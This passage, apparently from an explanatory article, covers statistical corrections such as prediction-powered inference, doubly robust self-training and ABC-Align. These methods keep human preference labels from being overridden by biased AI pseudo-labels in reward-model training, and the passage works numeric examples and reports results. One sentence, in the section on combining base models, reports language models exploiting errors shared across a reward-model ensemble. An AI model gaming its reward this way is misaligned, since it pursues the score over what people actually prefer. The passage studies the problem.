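| Reverse or shuffle labels | Two or more training runs, including one with a new seed | Reversing every label can make a length rule look responsive to people |
| Flip labels in a prompt | No training | Training may change a preference that a prompt cannot |
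| Remove unlabeled data | One training run | Pretraining still has its influence |
| Change the base model | One or more training runs | Different base models can share a prior |
| Check labeled pairs | One scoring pass | Memorized labels look like learning, and wrong labels look like overrides |
| Measure gradients | Extra computation on some batches | Pretraining and an inactive consistency loss don't appear |
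| Ask people about contested pairs | About 200 pairs, with several judgments each | The result doesn't identify the cause |
| Check for prior-data conflict | Little computation, but an explicit prior | A conflict doesn't show which side won |
| Scale the prior or labels | One training run per weight for a neural network | Small changes have little effect when either side dominates |
| Use influence functions | Gradients and an approximation of *H* | Estimates can fail for large groups of items |

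## Which training methods keep human labels in charge?

A developer can always stop pseudo-labels from overriding human labels by leaving out the unlabeled data, but loses whatever that data would have added. Prediction-powered inference, mentioned earlier as a way to correct an average, keeps the data and uses human labels to measure the model's error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that this gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions.

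### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer style A. A model favors A in 70 percent of 10,000 unlabeled comparisons. On 200 comparisons that people judged too, the model favors A in 72 percent and people do in 58 percent. The model overstates the preference by 14 points, so the corrected estimate is

0.70 + (0.58 − 0.72) = 0.56

The corrected estimate is unbiased, but it may not be precise. Suppose the model and people disagree on 60 of the 200 comparisons. Counting A as 1 and B as 0, the difference between label and prediction is 1 or −1 on those 60 and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.30 − 0.14² = 0.280. The standard error is

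√(0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + 0.280 / 200) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The labels alone give √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points, so the correction has made the estimate slightly worse. Nearly all of the error comes from measuring the model's bias with only 200 labels, and more unlabeled comparisons would not reduce that part. With the same averages, the correction helps only if the model and people disagree on fewer than about 52 of the 200. At 30 disagreements the standard error would be 2.6 points.

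*PPI++* (2023) repairs this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = people's average + λ × (model's average on unlabeled data − model's average on labeled data)

Setting λ to 0 uses the labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased at any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The most precise choice is

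λ = Cov(label, prediction) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) · Var(prediction)]

for *n* labeled and *N* unlabeled comparisons. In the example, people and the model both chose A in 100 of the 200 cases, so the covariance is 0.50 − 0.72 × 0.58 = 0.082 and λ is about 0.40. The estimate becomes 57.2 percent with a standard error of 3.2 points. Labels alone would need about 231 comparisons to be as precise, so 10,000 predictions from this model are worth about 31 human judgments. If the predictions had nothing to do with people's choices, the covariance would be zero and the method would ignore them.

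### From an average to a training loss

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same correction to training:

loss = average loss on pseudo-labels, over all data
 − average loss on pseudo-labels, over labeled data
 + average loss on true labels, over labeled data

If the labeled items are a random sample from the same population as the unlabeled ones, the average pseudo-label loss over all items and the average over labeled items have the same expected value for any setting of the model's parameters. The two averages therefore cancel in expectation, however wrong the pseudo-labels are, and leave the loss on true labels. If the pseudo-labels are all correct, the pseudo-label and true-label losses on the labeled items cancel instead, and the model trains as if people had labeled everything. Ordinary self-training can be written in almost the same way, but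 it divides both sums over labeled items by the total number of items rather than the number of labeled ones, which makes the correction far too small.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, show what this does to a single item. An unlabeled item keeps its pseudo-label as its training target. The target for a labeled item becomes

pseudo-label + (all items / labeled items) × (human label − pseudo-label)

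In the earlier round of self-training, 80 of the 800 pseudo-labels and ten of the 100 human labels were on pairs in which the accurate answer was the shorter one. Write 1 for a win by the longer answer. The model's pseudo-label is 1 on all 90 pairs, and people chose 0 on the ten they judged. With 900 pairs in total, the target for each of those ten is 1 + 9 × (0 − 1) = −8. The average target over the 90 pairs is

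(80 × 1 + 10 × (−8)) / 90 = 0

which is what people chose. Ordinary self-training had an average target of 80/90, the 0.89 at which the model settled.

The cancellation is exact here only because these conflict pairs make up a tenth of both groups. If the 100 labeled pairs had by chance included only seven of them, the average target would be 0.28, and the model would still favor the accurate answer. With three, the target would be 0.67, and the model would favor the longer answer. With more than ten, the target would be negative, so no probability could match it, and the loss would keep falling as the score gap grew. This may be one reason Zhu and colleagues found training directly on their loss unstable and phased the correction in gradually instead.

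Human labels can correct pseudo-labels only if the labeled and unlabeled pairs come from the same population. A developer who labels only coding questions cannot use those labels to correct pseudo-labels on medical advice. The pseudo-labels must also come from a model that did not train on the labels used for the correction. Pham and colleagues warn that a model fitted to those labels will tend to agree with them, so the correction shrinks toward zero while the errors on unlabeled pairs remain. The self-trained reward models of He and colleagues learned from the human labels first, so correcting them this way would require a separate set of labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that wastes fewer labels by training several predictors, each on all but one part of the labels, and checking each on the part it has not seen.

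If the labeled pairs differ from the pool in a known way, weighting them can correct for the difference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this when the answers people compared came from a different language model than the unlabeled answers. It weights each labeled pair by the probability of its two answers under the model that wrote the unlabeled answers, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the labeled ones. These weights could become extreme for long answers. If each of 200 tokens is 2 percent more likely under one model, the whole answer is about 52 times more likely.

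### Results on images

*Don't fear the unlabelled* extends the correction to any unlabeled loss, including entropy and consistency penalties. Its method, DeSSL, minimizes

label loss + λ × (unlabeled loss on unlabeled data − unlabeled loss on labeled data)

This amounts to fitting the labels while requiring the average unlabeled loss to be the same on labeled and unlabeled items. If that loss is entropy, for example, the model should be about as confident on the unlabeled items as on the labeled ones.

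The correction helped most clearly where pseudo-labels lowered accuracy. On a set of skin images with 1,000 labels and very unequal class sizes, average accuracy across classes was 26.9 percent with labels alone, 22.0 percent with pseudo-labels and 28.8 percent with corrected pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels had over-represented the most common class. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where pseudo-labels already work well, the original FixMatch reached 95.5 percent accuracy and a corrected version reached 95.4 percent.

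The formula for the best λ was less useful in practice because estimating it from a few labels gave unsatisfactory results. The guarantee of lower variance depends on that λ, which developers with few labels may not be able to find.

Zhu and colleagues also had mixed results. On photographs from 100 classes, with a fifth of the labels, models trained with their loss were 5.5 percentage points more accurate than those trained with ordinary self-training. In detecting objects around a car, their method scored higher than self-training with a sixteenth of the labels (12.3 against 11.6) but lower with a quarter of them (27.5 against 28.4).

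### Results on preferences

Pham and colleagues tested the correction on human choices between generated images. One of their AI labelers, Qwen2.5-VL, tended to favor coherent content and consistent style, while people gave more weight to photorealism. With a quarter of the human labels, the corrected method performed nearly as well as training on all of them. Xia and colleagues report that their corrected versions of preference training outperformed simple mixtures of human and AI labels on tasks including summarization and dialogue, though some of their tests used a model in place of people.

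Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, trained reward models, and their method deliberately gives up some of the protection. It combines three gradients:

(1 − *a* − *b*) × pseudo-labels on labeled pairs + *a* × human labels + *b* × pseudo-labels on unlabeled pairs

If *B* is the bias in the pseudo-label gradient, the bias of the combination is (1 − *a*)*B*. Setting *a* to 1 removes it. That is the choice in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025), a method called PP-SSL that adjusts only *b* during training. ABC-Align adjusts both. With plenty of unlabeled data, the value of *a* that minimizes the total error is

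*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of human labels and *S* is the noise in their gradient that the pseudo-labels cannot predict. If *B*² equals *S*/*n*, then *a* is 0.5, and with ten times as many labels it rises to 0.91. So people's judgments gain weight as they accumulate, however large the unlabeled pool is.

In one experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept 5 percent of the labels in a collection of about 78,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models labeled the rest, and their disagreements with the original labels were concentrated on matters of style such as length and formatting. Only the scoring layer was trainable. These are the accuracies in percent on held-out pairs:

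| Source of pseudo-labels | Agreement with labels | Labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2-large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Random scoring layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Pooling human labels with pseudo-labels did worse than using the human labels alone once the pseudo-label source agreed with them only 66 percent of the time. PP-SSL never did worse than the human labels alone. This comparison is the most direct evidence that a correction can protect a reward model from biased pseudo-labels.

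ABC-Align's lead is harder to interpret because adding labels from a random scoring layer, which contains no information about what people prefer, raised accuracy by five points. The extra data may have acted as regularization, or the difference may be chance. The method also measures bias over all the data, so it could accept an error confined to a few conflict pairs if that error is small compared with the noise from the rest. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the shorter answer would show whether that happened.

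Frankel and colleagues also tried DPO on UltraFeedback with 5 percent of the labels. Accuracy was 64 percent with labels alone, 69 percent with PP-SSL and 72 percent with ABC-Align. But GPT-4 supplied those labels. The pseudo-labels were the same labels with a random 10 percent flipped, so the test did not involve a systematic bias.

### How many labels a correction can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that there is a limit to what these corrections can save. They consider a developer who wants a model's average score, such as the share of its answers that people prefer. People's verdicts are yes or no, and so are those of a cheaper AI judge. Among unbiased methods that use a random sample of human verdicts and treat the judge as a black box, none can do better than multiply the effective number of human labels by

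1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit as the unlabeled pool grows.

High agreement does not guarantee a high correlation. If people and a judge each choose A 90 percent of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 82 percent of comparisons, but ρ is zero and the judge saves no labels.

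Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with people is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated model's true score, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Their concern is with new models, which may be better at a task than any available judge. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain was usually less than a factor of two even when this condition didn't hold. The exceptions were strong judges assessing much weaker models.

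The style example does not meet the condition, because the model agrees with people 70 percent of the time but the true rate is about 58 percent. The general formula still applies, and since ρ² is about 0.14 in this example, the gain is at most 16 percent.

The factor of two applies to estimating an average, not to training a reward model, so it does not contradict Pham and colleagues' fourfold saving. Training has a related limit. Frankel and colleagues prove that if *a* is 1, the variance of the gradient cannot fall below *S*/*n*, however many pseudo-labels the developer adds. Without accepting some bias, the largest possible gain over using human labels alone again has the form 1 / (1 − *r*²), where *r* is now the correlation between the gradients from human labels and pseudo-labels.

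### A minimum weight for human labels

A simpler method is to fix human labels' share of the loss, so that adding unlabeled data doesn't reduce it. Arazo and colleagues required a minimum number of labeled images in each batch, which worked partly in this way.

Setting a minimum weight for human labels limits the bias but does not remove it. In the style example, the estimate stays at about 0.64 when human labels have half the weight, however much data the developer collects. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about a self-training method that gives labeled items extra weight. Human labels determine the outcome on conflict pairs only if they have more than half the weight on those pairs, as in the earlier self-training example.

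Such a high floor can be wasteful. When Frankel and colleagues tried fixed mixtures, accuracy peaked with a weight of about 0.2 on human labels, which made up 5 percent of the data. A tenth of the pseudo-labels in that test were wrong, but the errors were random, and random errors tend to cancel out. The safe floor could be much higher for a source that systematically prefers long answers, and the experiment doesn't show how high.

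Weights can also vary from one example to the next, whereas a single floor treats labels on easy pairs and conflict pairs alike. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights reward-model training data drawn from mixed sources and reports good results on real human preferences.

### Labels where the prior is probably wrong

Developers can also ask people to label the pairs that the model is most likely to get wrong. In the round of self-training above, it would take more than 80 human labels on conflict pairs to outnumber the wrong pseudo-labels. Collecting that many takes over 800 labels if pairs are chosen at random and a tenth of them are conflict pairs, but just over 160 if the developer makes half the pairs conflict pairs.

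Choosing pairs this way breaks the condition that labeled and unlabeled items come from the same population, so a developer who also uses a correction has to weight the labels. If conflict pairs make up a tenth of the pool but half of the labeled set, each conflict pair gets a weight of 0.2 and every other pair gets a weight of 1.8. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) handles a harder case, in which earlier answers determine which comparison people see next, but it ranks language models rather than training a reward model.

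The evidence for combining the two measures is indirect because it comes from querying an AI judge, not people. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a limited number of these queries to find the best items in a set. Choosing comparisons better raised the share of the best items found from 0.50 to 0.51. Correcting the judge's bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82. Better selection might help more on its own when people provide the labels, because fresh human labels would themselves reduce the bias.

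Targeting also requires guessing where the prior is wrong. A developer who looks only for length bias may miss a bias toward confident language, so some labels should still go to randomly chosen pairs.

### Combining different base models

Correcting pseudo-labels does not remove preferences that a reward model inherits from pretraining. One response is to train reward models from several base models on the same labels, put their scores on a common scale, and average them.

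Suppose the human labels add 0.3 to the score gap between two answers, in favor of the one people chose, while one base model's prior adds −1.3 and another's adds 0.9. The gaps are then −1.0 and 1.2, and their average of 0.1 favors the chosen answer. If the second prior were −0.9, the average would be −0.8, and the priors would still override the labels. Averaging therefore helps when the priors favor different answers, as with Llama's "Freedom" and Gemma's "Love", but not when every base model's prior favors longer answers.

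Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of the reward models described earlier. Combining models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining models from the same run, and both beat a single model. But language models trained on the combined scores still exploited errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in more than their random seeds, so reward models built from them might share fewer errors. Frankel and colleagues used pseudo-labels from several model families, but only one at a time, so their results do not show whether this is true.

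An ensemble can also help choose which pairs people should label. When a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model trained on the same labels score different responses higher, at least one of them doesn't match what people would choose, and a new human label for that pair will show which.
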